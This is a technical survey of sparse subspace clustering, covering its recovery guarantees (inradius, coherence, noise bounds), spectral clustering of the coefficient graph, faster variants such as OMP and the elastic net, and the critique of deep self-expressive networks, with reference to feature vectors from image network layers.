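In real data, the angles between subspaces are far smaller than the condition requires. The video motions are less than 10 degrees apart. For photographs of faces, where each person's subspace has about nine dimensions, Elhamifar and Vidal measured angles between 10 and 20 degrees. The synthetic tests with four-dimensional subspaces used angles from 6 to 60 degrees, and none of these settings could satisfy the condition either, though l1 minimisation solved some of them without error.

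The repaired example shows the same gap on a small scale. The plane and the lines are about 26 degrees apart, so the condition requires σ to be more than √2 × 0.9, or 1.27, but the best pair of helpers has σ = 0.89. The l1 solution is still correct. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails it may still give good representations.

### How evenly the vectors cover their subspace

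*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011) gives a much less restrictive condition. It uses only one direction for each vector in the data, whereas the angle condition uses every direction in S.

The argument scores each vector by its inner product with a vector v in S, chosen so that no helper from S scores above 1 or below −1. The score of y is the weighted sum of its helpers' scores, so if all the helpers are from S, the l1 norm of their weights must be at least the score of y. By a standard result on linear programs, the smallest possible l1 norm equals the highest score that any such v gives y. The v that gives this score is the dual point of y, and its direction is the dual direction. If every vector outside S scores strictly between −1 and 1 under this v, a unit of weight on an outside vector adds less to the score of y than a unit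 on the best inside vectors, so the l1 solution uses no outside vectors.

The repair moves the dual point from (10, 0, 0) to (1.053, 0, 0), which lowers the outside vectors' scores from 9 to 0.947. The two added vectors now score exactly 1, and the original companions score 0.105.

*Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (Robinson, Vidal and You, 2019) turns this argument into an exact test for a single vector y. All l1 solutions for y are subspace-preserving if and only if some optimal v keeps every outside score strictly between −1 and 1. In this test, v may also have a component at right angles to S, which changes the outside scores but not the inside ones.

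Soltanolkotabi and Candès replace the length of the dual point v with a bound based on the inradius r, which is easier to picture. The inradius is the radius of the largest ball, centred at the origin within S, that fits inside the convex hull of the helpers and their negatives. The hull contains a point at distance r in the direction of v, and no point in the hull scores above 1, so v can't be longer than 1/r. The coherence is the largest absolute inner product between an outside vector and the dual direction. An outside vector's score is therefore at most the coherence divided by r. If the coherence is below the inradius, the representation is subspace-preserving. Their theorem covers a whole subspace by comparing its largest coherence with its smallest inradius.

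The inradius measures how evenly the data cover their subspace. Robinson and colleagues show that it equals the cosine of the covering radius, which is the largest angle between any direction in the subspace and the nearest helper or its negative. Before the repair, y was 84 degrees from both companions, so the inradius was 0.1. The table gives the values for y as more vectors are added to the plane, while the coherence stays at 0.90.

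| Helpers in the plane | Inside cost of y | Outside score | Inradius | l1 solution | Coherence below inradius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, ±0.995, 0) | 10 | 9.0 | 0.10 | wrong | no |
| also (0.95, ±0.312, 0) | 1.05 | 0.947 | 0.84 | correct | no |
| also (0.63, ±0.777, 0) | 1.05 | 0.947 | 0.95 | correct | yes |

The last pair of vectors closes a gap elsewhere in the plane, which changes the inradius but not how y is represented. The inradius condition is therefore also sufficient but not necessary. It is still better than the angle condition, which the third row can't satisfy, and Soltanolkotabi and Candès proved that every arrangement that meets the angle condition also meets theirs.

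In a plane spanned by two channels, feature vectors without negative entries all lie between the two positive axes. The direction (1, −1) is at least 45 degrees from every vector and its negative, so the inradius can't exceed 0.71, however many images the pool contains.

These conditions also can't be used to certify a clustering of activations. Computing the coherence or the inradius requires knowing which vectors belong to which subspace, which is what the method is meant to find. Soltanolkotabi and Candès note that even when the groups are known, checking their condition is NP-hard in general, although a slightly less restrictive version is tractable. The theorems do explain which arrangements are favourable, and later work has extended this explanation to other settings. For example, *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries* (2018) compares coherence and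 inradius in the same way for incomplete data.

### Random vectors and crossing subspaces

Two planes that cross in a line, such as the ones that contained p, q, r and s earlier, are not disjoint. The exact test can't hold for both planes, because representing a vector on that line would have to take a smaller sum of absolute coefficients in each plane than in the other. But the data may contain no vector on the line. The condition of Soltanolkotabi and Candès depends only on the vectors in the data, so it can hold for subspaces that intersect.

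To make this precise, they fixed the subspaces and placed the vectors at random on each one. They measured how close two subspaces are by their affinity, the square root of the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. For two d-dimensional subspaces, affinity is 0 when they are perpendicular and √d when they coincide. Apart from logarithmic factors, the solutions are subspace-preserving with high probability if the affinity is below a constant times √d. The subspaces can therefore share a few dimensions if their remaining principal angles are large.

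One test used two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space, with 200 vectors in each. When the subspaces shared up to three dimensions, every vector's representation used only vectors from its own subspace. When they shared six, the final clustering still had almost no errors, because the clustering step tolerates some links between vectors from different subspaces.

The theorem guarantees far less than these results show. With its constant at the large-sample value, the formula allows an affinity of at most about 0.009√d in this test, but three shared dimensions give at least 0.55√d. The subspaces would need thousands of dimensions for even one shared dimension to meet the condition. The proof shows that the method can work in principle when subspaces intersect, but the evidence that it does so at ordinary sizes comes from the simulations.

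A second theorem places the subspaces at random too. If each of them contains ρd + 1 vectors and the pool contains n in total, the solutions are subspace-preserving with high probability when

d < c² log ρ / (12 log n) · F,

where F is the number of channels and c² is 1/8 for large ρ. The permitted dimension grows almost in proportion to F. Under the angle condition it could grow only like √F, because the cosine of the smallest angle between random subspaces is roughly proportional to √(d/F) and has to stay below 1/√d. The number of subspaces enters only through log n, so their dimensions may add up to far more than F.

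The constants also make this condition impossible to meet for 19,600 vectors in 512 channels, whatever the subspace dimension d. In the formula, log ρ is capped at d/2, so the right-hand side is at most 0.27d, which is less than d. The simulations of Soltanolkotabi and Candès were again more favourable, with subspace-preserving solutions even for ten random subspaces of 7 to 10 dimensions each in a space of only 50 dimensions.

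Assuming random placement is also optimistic. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, observe that vectors spread uniformly over each subspace are a poor model of the motion and face data, which vary mostly along a few directions. Feature vectors are probably closer to those data than to uniform samples, since common variants of a concept will outnumber rare ones.

### Vectors that belong to no subspace

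Some vectors may fit no group. Soltanolkotabi and Candès model these outliers as random directions in the whole space and detect them by the l1 norm of the weights needed to reproduce them. This norm is of the order of √F for a random direction, but at most about √d for a vector from a well-covered d-dimensional subspace. Their algorithm solves the usual l1 problem for every vector and discards those whose weights have an l1 norm above a threshold, which is about 5.7 for 19,600 vectors in 512 channels.

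They proved that with a somewhat lower threshold, the procedure finds all the outliers with high probability, even if their number grows exponentially with √F. If the genuine vectors are spread at random over their subspaces, the procedure also keeps all of them, as long as the number of outliers stays within a limit that depends on F/d. The procedure can therefore work even when outliers outnumber the genuine vectors.

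In tests with five-dimensional subspaces and equal numbers of genuine vectors and outliers, using the higher threshold in 50 dimensions removed every outlier but also a few genuine vectors. The higher threshold separated the two groups without error in 100 dimensions, while the lower threshold, which the proof covers, needed 200 dimensions to do so.

Outliers in a network layer may not look like random directions. For a patch that shows half a wheel and half a street, wheel vectors and street vectors can reproduce the mixture using coefficients with a small ℓ1 norm. If the two patterns are equally strong and at right angles, the mixture, scaled to length 1, needs an ℓ1 norm at most about 1.4 times the larger of the norms needed for its parts. The threshold would usually miss it. The procedure might also discard a genuine but isolated variant of a concept, because its coefficients can have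 a large ℓ1 norm, as those for y did within its own plane.

### Noise

All the results so far assume that the vectors lie exactly in their subspaces. Wang and Xu analysed the version that allows a reconstruction error, weighted by γ. Because the vectors used for the reconstruction are noisy too, the dual point no longer lies within the subspace, and some errors can tilt it towards a vector from outside the subspace.

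Their main theorem covers the worst case, in which the noise may take any form as long as it is short. Suppose that the clean vectors have length 1, that no noise vector is longer than δ, and that every subspace has the same inradius r and coherence m, with m below r. If

δ ≤ r(r − m) / (2 + 7r),

then for a suitable γ every vector gets a nonzero and subspace-preserving set of weights. The weights fall exactly on the right subspace, even though the data are only approximately in it.

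With r = 0.7 and m = 0.3, the permitted noise is about 4 percent of a vector's length. The limit is at most one ninth of the length, reached only with perfect coverage and zero coherence. Wang and Xu leave open whether a better proof could raise the limit to the full gap between r and m.

The range for γ is also narrow in such cases. With the same r and m and noise of 2 percent, the theorem allows values from about 1.5 to 6.6. Without noise, any γ above 1/r works. Elhamifar and Vidal's setting for motion would give a γ of at least 800 for vectors of length 1, which the theorem allows in this example only if the noise is below about 0.02 percent. The theorem can't be used to set γ, because nobody knows r, m and δ in advance. Wang and Xu suggest starting near the smallest value that gives every vector some weight, or adjusting γ for each vector until it has roughly the desired number of helpers.

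Random noise does much less harm. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.04 with any fixed direction, so random noise of length δ changes a score by about 0.04δ. Wang and Xu show that the tolerable amount of random noise grows with the number of channels and can exceed the signal. If the vectors are also random within their subspaces, the limit is proportional to F^(1/4)/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of how close the subspaces are.

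*Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) independently studied noise under a statistical model of the data. According to Wang and Xu's comparison, the 2013 analysis permits only a constant level of noise, but it gives the better limit once d exceeds the order of √F (about 23 for 512 channels). *Provable Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering using Greedy Neighbor Selection* (2020) again allowed noise of any form and gave worst-case guarantees for a faster procedure that selects helpers one at a time.

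For feature vectors, the worst-case result is probably more relevant. The part of a concept that a low-dimensional subspace leaves out is mostly real variation, such as lighting or texture, which is unlikely to point in random directions. The worst-case theorem allows some choice in how to divide variation into signal and noise. A concept whose variation fades gradually over ten directions can be treated as three-dimensional with more noise or as six-dimensional with less. Fewer dimensions usually mean a larger inradius, and Wang and Xu point out that the guarantee holds if any such division satisfies the condition, and that the user doesn't need to know which one does.

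## 2011 to 2016: from weights to a similarity matrix, and to larger data

The coefficient matrix C records which vectors reconstruct which, but it doesn't divide them into groups. To group them, Elhamifar and Vidal turn C into a weighted graph, where each node is a feature vector and each edge has a weight, and then split the graph into clusters. From 2011, other researchers showed that a correct C can still give a graph that splits in the wrong places. They also looked for ways to compute C for tens of thousands of vectors.

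### From weights to edges

The edge weights form the similarity matrix

W = |C| + |C|ᵀ.

Here |C| contains the absolute values of the entries of C, and |C|ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The edge between vectors i and j therefore has weight |c_ij| + |c_ji|.

The two terms are needed because an edge has no direction, but φ_i may help reconstruct φ_j without the reverse being true. Adding both weights creates an edge if either vector helps reconstruct the other. One could instead require C to be symmetric, but Elhamifar and Vidal report that this makes the optimisation more complex and works no better in practice.

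The similarity matrix uses absolute values because a negative weight is as good a sign of a shared subspace as a positive one. For example, in p = 2s − q, the vector q has weight −1 but lies in the same plane as p. Two patches are "similar" here if one is useful for reconstructing the other, so patches with quite different activations can have a strong edge between them.

Elhamifar and Vidal also recommend dividing each column of C by its largest absolute entry before building W. A long vector reconstructed from short ones has large weights, and the clustering step would otherwise favor its edges. Isolated vectors can cause the same problem even when all vectors have length 1. In the previous section, for example, y needed a weight of 5 on each of its two original companions. This rescaling lowered the average error on the Hopkins 155 videos from 2.79 to 2.18 percent. However, it also strengthens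 the edges of a vector whose weights were all close to zero, even if those weights reflected only noise.

In the three-lines example, the l1 solution puts a weight of −1 on the opposite vector, so W has three edges of weight 2 and the graph consists of three separate pairs. The l2 solution gives edges of weight 1 between opposite vectors and 0.5 between vectors on different lines, so the graph connects all six vectors.

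### Spectral clustering

The simplest way to get groups is to take the connected pieces of the graph, but a single false edge between two groups would merge them. Spectral clustering also uses the strength of the edges.

Suppose each node i has a number f_i. The sum of w_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all edges measures how much the numbers differ between connected nodes. It is zero only if the numbers are constant within each connected piece. This sum equals fᵀ(D − W)f, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. The matrix D − W is the graph's Laplacian.

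An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. The Laplacian's eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the assignments that are constant on every piece, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. Elhamifar and Vidal use the normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), which compensates for differences in degree. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and it also has as many zero eigenvalues as there are pieces.

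To find k groups, the algorithm computes the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues and writes them side by side as columns, so that each node has a row of k numbers. It then scales every row to length 1 and runs k-means on the rows. K-means can fail on the original vectors, but it works on these rows because, when the graph has exactly k pieces, all nodes in a piece have the same row and rows from different pieces are at right angles.

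If k is unknown, a common rule is to sort the eigenvalues and estimate k as the number of eigenvalues before the largest jump, called the eigengap. The table shows how this works for the three lines.

| Norm minimised | Edge weight within a line | Edge weight across lines | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| l∞ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

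The eigengap correctly gives three groups for l1. For l2, the largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. But the eigenvectors for the three smallest eigenvalues are still constant on each line, so spectral clustering finds the right groups if the user asks for three. For l∞, all the edges have equal weight, so the graph contains no information about the lines.

More generally, suppose that a share s of each vector's edge weight goes to vectors on the other lines and is spread evenly over them. The eigenvalues are then 0, 1.5s (twice) and 2 − s (three times). The eigengap gives three groups when s is below one half. If the user supplies the number of groups, the clustering is correct for any s below 0.8, at which point all edges are equal. These limits assume that the errors are spread evenly, because false edges concentrated on a few vectors can move those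 vectors to the wrong group.

Real data show a similar tolerance. *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* includes a test on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. With weights based on the l2 norm, 82 percent of the total weight fell on images of the wrong digit, compared with 90 percent if the weight were spread evenly over all the images. Spectral clustering, with the number of clusters set to the number of digits, still grouped 80 percent of the images correctly.

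The tolerance has limits. In synthetic tests by Elhamifar and Vidal, when subspaces were very close together, adding vectors slightly reduced the share of weight on wrong subspaces but increased the clustering error because the number of false edges grew.

In principle, the method can find the number of subspaces by counting the connected pieces of the graph. But estimating this number from the eigenvalues is often unreliable when the data is noisy, so Elhamifar and Vidal gave every method the correct number in their tests on real data. This isn't possible for a network layer, because nobody knows how many concepts it contains.

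### Motion and faces

In the motion tests, the vectors of points on the same rigid object lie close to a linear subspace of at most four dimensions. On the 120 videos with two motions, the method's average error was 1.52 percent, compared with 2.13 percent for the low-rank competitor with its clean-up step. The median error was zero, so the method sorted at least half of these videos perfectly. The average error over all videos stayed below 2.5 percent for a wide range of γ.

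The Extended Yale B collection of face photographs is a better test than the motion videos of whether self-representation can work without relying on distance. Many of its images had close neighbours that showed a different person, while nearly every point in the motion videos had closest neighbours from the same motion. The collection contains 64 frontal images of each of 38 people under different lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal reduced each image to 48 by 42 pixels, which gave vectors with 2,016 entries. They split the people into three groups of ten and one of eight, and tested every possible selection of two, three, five, eight or ten people within a group.

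| People to separate | Sparse self-representation | Low-rank with clean-up | Low-rank without clean-up | Local subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.86% | 2.54% | 9.52% | 32.80% |
| 3 | 3.10% | 4.21% | 19.52% | 52.29% |
| 5 | 4.31% | 6.90% | 34.16% | 58.02% |
| 8 | 5.85% | 14.34% | 41.19% | 59.19% |
| 10 | 10.94% | 22.92% | 38.85% | 60.42% |

The table gives average errors. The method in the last column fits a small subspace around each vector and its nearest neighbours, and it does badly when those neighbours show other people. The averages for ten people come from only three selections, one per group of ten, so they are much less certain than the others.

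Another experiment suggests that most of the remaining errors came from shadows and highlights. When Elhamifar and Vidal removed these from each person's images separately, the error for ten people fell to 0.89 percent, although the angles between the people's subspaces were still small. Separate cleaning is possible only if the groups are already known. Cleaning all the images together, which doesn't require knowing the groups, gave an error of 11.46 percent, slightly worse than no cleaning.

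The error also grows with the number of groups. When *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* repeated the face test with all 38 people, the l1 method grouped only 69 percent of the images correctly. A set of photographs could easily contain 38 visual concepts.

### When one subspace splits

Even if C is entirely subspace-preserving, the clustering can be wrong, because the vectors within a subspace may not form one connected piece. With l1 minimisation, a vector in a d-dimensional subspace typically uses only d others, however many are available. If two sets of vectors in the same subspace use only members of their own set, the graph splits the subspace in two.

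This also affects the rest of the clustering. If a user asks for ten groups and the graph has eleven pieces, the algorithm has to put two pieces in one group or divide a piece, and the edges don't show which two belong together.

Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011), in *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, worked out when this can happen. They assumed that the vectors are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three vectors of a three-dimensional subspace lying in one plane. Their results depend on the dimension:

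- In two-dimensional and three-dimensional subspaces, the graph is always connected.
- In four-dimensional subspaces, it can fall apart. They proved this with a counterexample.
- For higher dimensions, they described similar counterexamples without giving a proof.

The proof for planes starts from the fact that each vector or its negative lies strictly between its two neighbours in angle, so the arc between those neighbours covers it. Following the neighbours in one direction leads back to the starting point, and the arcs along the way cover the whole circle. The arcs of a second connected piece would have to overlap with these, but Nasihatkon and Hartley prove that vectors with overlapping arcs are always linked, so a second piece cannot exist. In three dimensions, the arcs become triangles on a sphere. The triangles of one piece can leave holes, but each hole is smaller than half the sphere.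 A second piece would have to fit inside one of these holes and would then leave a hole larger than half the sphere around itself, which is impossible. In four dimensions, there is room for both pieces.

The counterexample places vectors around two circles that don't meet. One version uses two sets of vectors, (cos t, sin t, ±0.3, ±0.3) and (±0.3, ±0.3, cos t, sin t), with t in steps of 20 degrees, and keeps only one vector from each opposite pair. The l1 solution for a vector puts a weight of 0.5 on each of its two neighbours along the circle and about 0.03 on each of the two vectors that differ from it only in the sign of one small coordinate. All four are in the same set as the vector itself, so no edge connects the two sets. The sets stay disconnected when the vectors change slightly, so the split doesn't depend on these exact values.

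Splitting these vectors is arguably reasonable, since each set lies fairly close to its own plane. But Nasihatkon and Hartley point out that the two sets can also come very close to each other and still remain disconnected. A concept with two families of variants could split this way, so the user would see two groups.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Elhamifar and Vidal report that in their extensive experiments, the vectors of one subspace always formed a single piece. Still, *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2016) raises the same objection for noisy data, where ruling out false edges doesn't ensure correct groups.

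Elhamifar and Vidal suggested adding a penalty that encourages all vectors to use the same few helpers, which would link the members of a subspace. The penalty sums the l2 norms of the rows of C, so unused vectors add nothing to it. Its weight has to be small, because minimising the penalty alone would connect the wrong vectors in the three-lines example. The correct solution there has a penalty of 6, while a solution that reconstructs the vectors on one line from the other two lines has a penalty of only 4.9. They also mention merging pieces whose subspaces lie at a small angle, but the result can depend heavily on the chosen threshold and dimensions.

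### Choosing vectors one at a time

Computing C is also slow, because l1 minimisation has to solve a problem with n − 1 unknowns for each of the n vectors. Orthogonal matching pursuit replaces this with a series of simple choices. To represent a vector y of length 1, the algorithm

1. starts with y itself as the remainder,
2. finds the vector that has the largest absolute inner product with the remainder and adds it to the chosen set,
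3. computes the best approximation of y from the chosen set and subtracts it from y to get the new remainder,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the remainder is small enough or the set has reached a fixed size.

Matching pursuit's result can differ from the l1 solution even when both are correct. For example, y = (1, 0, 0) from the previous section has the companions (0.1, ±0.995, 0) and (0.95, ±0.312, 0) in its plane, and the vectors (0.9, 0, ±0.436) lie outside it. The l1 solution uses the two companions closest to y. Matching pursuit also starts with one of these, say (0.95, 0.312, 0), which leaves a remainder of about (0.10, −0.30, 0). The vector that best matches this remainder is (0.1, −0.995, 0), which is 84 degrees from y. These two vectors reproduce y exactly, with weights of about 1.02 and 0.32.

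The first step can go wrong because it depends only on the angle to y. Without the two vectors at (0.95, ±0.312, 0), the algorithm would have started with a vector from outside the plane. If the subspaces are independent and the algorithm continues until the remainder is zero, such mistakes don't matter, because the wrong vectors end up with zero weight.

For other subspaces, *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* gives a guarantee similar to the one for l1 but harder to satisfy. It holds if all inner products between unit vectors from different subspaces are smaller than the square of the inradius. With an inradius of 0.7, the limit is 0.49, so vectors from different subspaces have to be at least 61 degrees apart. If the subspaces and vectors are random, the guarantee requires the same bound on the dimension as for l1, and the difference in the probability of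 success disappears as the vectors fill the subspaces more densely.

In synthetic tests with 6,000 vectors, matching pursuit was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as l1 minimisation. But it put more weight on the wrong subspaces, and its graphs were less well connected. Connectivity here is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian for each true group, which is zero if the group has split.

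The results on real images were less clear-cut, and they show that putting less weight on the wrong images doesn't guarantee better groups. On 6,000 MNIST digits, matching pursuit put 33 percent of its weight on images of other digits, against 16 percent for l1 minimisation. Yet it grouped 91.25 percent of the images correctly, against 85.60 percent for l1, and took under 13 minutes instead of almost four hours. On faces, matching pursuit was also more accurate with all 38 people (78 percent), but less accurate with ten (86 percent against 92).

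### The elastic net

A different approach keeps the optimisation problem but changes the penalty so that more vectors can share the weight. The elastic net, which statisticians had developed for regression, combines the l1 norm with the squared l2 norm:

minimise λ‖c_j‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖c_j‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φ_j − Φc_j‖₂², with c_jj = 0.

Setting λ = 1 gives the l1 method for noisy data, and λ = 0 leaves only the l2 penalty. Others had already used this mixture of penalties for subspace clustering. *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering* (You, Li and colleagues, 2016) explained how it balances having correct edges against having enough of them, and gave a fast way to solve the optimization problem.

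Their analysis centres on the oracle point, δ = γ(φ_j − Φc_j), which is the reconstruction error of the best solution multiplied by γ. At that solution, changing any nonzero weight slightly must leave the total unchanged to first order. This gives a simple formula for every weight. If the absolute inner product |φ_iᵀδ| is at most λ, then φ_i gets no weight. Otherwise, its weight is

c_ij = ±(|φ_iᵀδ| − λ) / (1 − λ),

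with the same sign as the inner product. For vectors of length 1, those with nonzero weights are exactly the ones close enough in angle to δ or −δ. These two caps on the unit sphere form the oracle region.

The formula shows why the elastic net improves connectivity. With l1 alone, one or two of fifty nearly identical patches of road in the pool may get all the weight. The elastic net gives identical vectors identical weights and gives every vector inside the region some weight, so the number of helpers can exceed the dimension of the subspace.

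A larger region risks including vectors from other subspaces too. Chong You and colleagues prove that a vector's representation is subspace-preserving if and only if the oracle region computed from that vector's own subspace contains no outside vectors. For y in the last example, with γ very large, the elastic net uses only the two nearest companions when λ is above about 0.90. At λ = 0.95, the caps have a radius of 22 degrees, and the outside vectors are 26 degrees from y. At λ = 0.5, the radius is 43 degrees and the outside vectors get 44 percent of the weight. The region still doesn't reach the companions at 84 degrees, so in this case lowering λ adds only false edges.

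In general, the representation is subspace-preserving if the coherence between the outside vectors and the oracle point is at most

r² / (r + (1 − λ)/λ),

where r is the inradius. As λ approaches 1, the limit approaches r, as in the earlier l1 condition. With r = 0.7, it is 0.65 for λ = 0.95, 0.29 for λ = 0.5 and only 0.05 for λ = 0.1. The limit always rises with λ, but You and colleagues also give an example in which the region itself is larger at λ = 0.95 than at 0.88.

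They also prove a less demanding version, in which r is the coherence between the oracle point and the nearest vector from the correct subspace. This version requires good coverage only near the oracle point, so it suits activations without negative entries, which can't cover their whole subspace evenly. Unlike the inradius condition, it is easy to check if the correct groups are known.

The oracle region also leads to a faster algorithm. Vectors outside the region don't affect the solution, so the algorithm can leave them out. It starts with a small active set of vectors and solves the elastic net problem for these alone. It then computes the oracle point and compares it with every vector in the pool. Those inside the new region become the next active set, and the process repeats until no new vectors enter. Each round before the last lowers the objective, so no active set can occur twice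 and the algorithm reaches the best solution in a finite number of rounds. In their tests on real data, You and colleagues stopped after at most two rounds because further ones didn't improve the clustering.

For 19,600 vectors from VGG16, comparing the oracle point with the whole pool takes about 10 million multiplications per vector in each round. The computationally intensive optimisation uses only the active set.

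### Results on larger collections

Chong You and colleagues compared the methods on four collections. Coil-100 has 7,200 photographs, showing 100 objects from 72 angles each. PIE has 11,554 photographs of 68 faces, and the full MNIST has 70,000 digits. CovType has 581,012 records of forest land, each described by 54 numbers. The table gives the percentage of correctly grouped items and the total running time, including spectral clustering.

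| Collection | Matching pursuit | l1 with a standard solver | Elastic net with active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil-100 | 33.64%, 2 min | 53.75%, 16 min | 69.24%, 3 min |
| PIE | 11.28%, 8 min | 39.05%, 67 min | 52.98%, 13 min |
| MNIST | 46.84%, 24 min | 92.46%, 1,350 min | 93.79%, 28 min |
| CovType | 48.76%, 783 min | not finished in 7 days | 53.52%, 1,452 min |

The elastic net was the most accurate method on every collection. On MNIST it was about 48 times as fast as l1 with the standard solver. A second l1 solver reached 57.10 percent accuracy on Coil-100 in 127 minutes but ran out of memory on MNIST, because it stores the inner products of all pairs of vectors. For 70,000 vectors, that takes about 39 gigabytes in double precision.

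Much of the speedup probably comes from the solver, not the penalty. Chong You and colleagues show that their algorithm also works for pure l1 with a small change, but the comparison doesn't include that version, so it doesn't show how much time the elastic net itself saves.

Better connectivity doesn't fully explain the gain in accuracy either. On PIE, the best λ was 0.1, and the elastic net used an average of 82 helpers per vector, against 20 for l1. But on the other three collections, the best λ was 0.95, close to pure l1. The elastic net used hardly more helpers than l1 on MNIST (26.6 against 25.4) and slightly fewer on Coil-100 (6.3 against 7.0), where its accuracy was more than 15 percentage points higher. The two methods also used different values of γ on Coil-100, so the penalty may not account for all of that gain.

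A simple method that links each vector to a few of its nearest neighbours grouped 61.32 percent of Coil-100 correctly in two minutes, a better result than either l1 solver's. Photographs of an object taken five degrees apart look much alike, so distance is a good guide to which photographs in this collection belong together.

Matching pursuit's accuracy on MNIST fell from 91.25 percent on 6,000 images to 46.84 percent on all 70,000. This drop is harder to explain, because both tests reduced each image to 500 numbers in the same way. It suggests that good results on a sample may not carry over to the full dataset.

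All these figures are for the settings that You and colleagues found gave the highest accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct groups. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.95, and the best γ from 3 to 200 times its lower limit. A user with unlabelled feature vectors would have to choose λ and γ some other way.

Later researchers tried to make the greedy approach more accurate without losing its speed. Chen, Li and Gu (2017), in *Active Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Subspace Clustering*, updated the data vectors and randomly left some out to better balance keeping groups connected with avoiding false edges. Hashemi and Vikalo (2017), in *Accelerated Sparse Subspace Clustering*, changed how the algorithm picks the next vector. Their method removes from each candidate the part that the chosen vectors already cover, then picks the candidate whose remaining part best matches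 the part of the target vector not yet represented. It can also add several vectors at once.

In the example with y, all three unused companions in the plane would then tie for the second place, because any of them would complete the reconstruction. In synthetic tests, this method was nearly as fast as matching pursuit and more accurate. The difference was largest when Hashemi and Vikalo made vectors from different subspaces more alike by adding a random multiple of the same vector to each. However, their proof that the method is subspace-preserving covers only independent subspaces, and the tests used five six-dimensional subspaces in a nine-dimensional space, which are not independent. The largest test had 5,000 vectors, about a quarter of the number that VGG16 produces from a hundred images.

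## 2017 to 2021: self-representation inside networks, and concepts as single directions

The guarantees for self-representation assume that data lie close to linear subspaces. Photographs of one face under changing light roughly fit this assumption, but turning the head or changing the expression moves the image along a curve. From 2017, researchers tried to straighten such curves by training networks to produce feature vectors that could each be written as a linear combination of the others. During the same years, other researchers looked for concepts inside trained image classifiers without using self-representation.

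### A layer that holds the coefficient matrix

*Deep Subspace Clustering Networks* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) starts from an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an image into a feature vector and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. Each whole image has one feature vector, so n is the number of images.

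Between the two halves they inserted a self-expressive layer, which replaces each image's feature vector with a weighted sum of the other images' vectors. The weights of this layer are the entries of C, so gradient descent can train them together with the rest of the network. The objective is

minimise ½‖X − X̂‖_F² + β‖C‖ + (γ/2)‖Φ − ΦC‖_F², with a zero diagonal in C.

X contains the images, X̂ the decoder's reconstructions and Φ the feature vectors. The penalty on C, weighted by β, is either the l1 norm or a squared l2 norm. The last two terms are the same as in the ordinary method for noisy data, except that Φ can now change too.

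For the 2,432 photographs in Extended Yale B, the self-expressive layer has 5,914,624 weights, while the encoder and decoder together have about 15,000. To train so many weights on so few images, Ji and colleagues first trained the autoencoder alone, then added the layer and continued training with all the images in a single batch.

The results looked like a large advance. With all 38 people, the squared l2 version put 2.67 percent of the photographs in the wrong group, compared with 27.51 percent for the l1 method on raw pixels and 11.64 percent for the best older method. Its error grew slowly as people were added, starting from 1.59 percent with ten. The l1 method still had an error of 25.33 percent on features from the pretrained autoencoder, so Ji and colleagues credited the improvement to training the features and weights jointly. They also used heuristics from earlier work to clean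 up C before clustering, and referred readers to their code for the details.

Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Deep Subspace Clustering Networks*, reported that the method's accuracy dropped considerably when the images were noisy or when pretraining stopped some epochs (passes through the data) too early or too late.

### Perfect scores without structure

Haeffele, You and Vidal showed in *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (2020) that the objective itself is flawed. If the encoder's outputs shrink to a tenth of their size and the decoder's input weights grow tenfold, the reconstructed images stay the same but the self-representation error falls to a hundredth of its value. The decoder can compensate for a smaller C in the same way, since it receives ΦC. Both of the last two terms can therefore be made arbitrarily small without changing how the vectors are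 arranged. When Haeffele and colleagues reran the original code on Extended Yale B, the features shrank throughout training.

Fixing the total size of the features prevents the shrinking but allows a different degenerate solution. Haeffele and colleagues proved that if the equation Φ = ΦC holds exactly, minimising the l1 norm of C makes all but two feature vectors zero, and those two are equal or opposite.

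The lengths of the vectors explain why. Let p₁ be the length of the longest vector, p₂ the next, and so on. A weighted sum can't be longer than the l1 norm of its weights times the longest vector in it. The longest vector therefore needs weights with an l1 norm of at least p₁/p₂, and every other vector k needs at least p_k/p₁. The total is at least

p₁/p₂ + p₂/p₁ + (p₃ + … + p_n)/p₁.

The first two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only if p₁ = p₂. The last term is zero only if all the remaining vectors are zero. For 2,432 photographs, this solution has a total l1 norm of 2, whereas any solution in which all vectors have the same length has a norm of at least 2,432.

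Setting a minimum size for each channel leads to the same result. If the penalty is the l2 norm of all the entries of C instead of the l1 norm, the best solution places all the vectors on one line.

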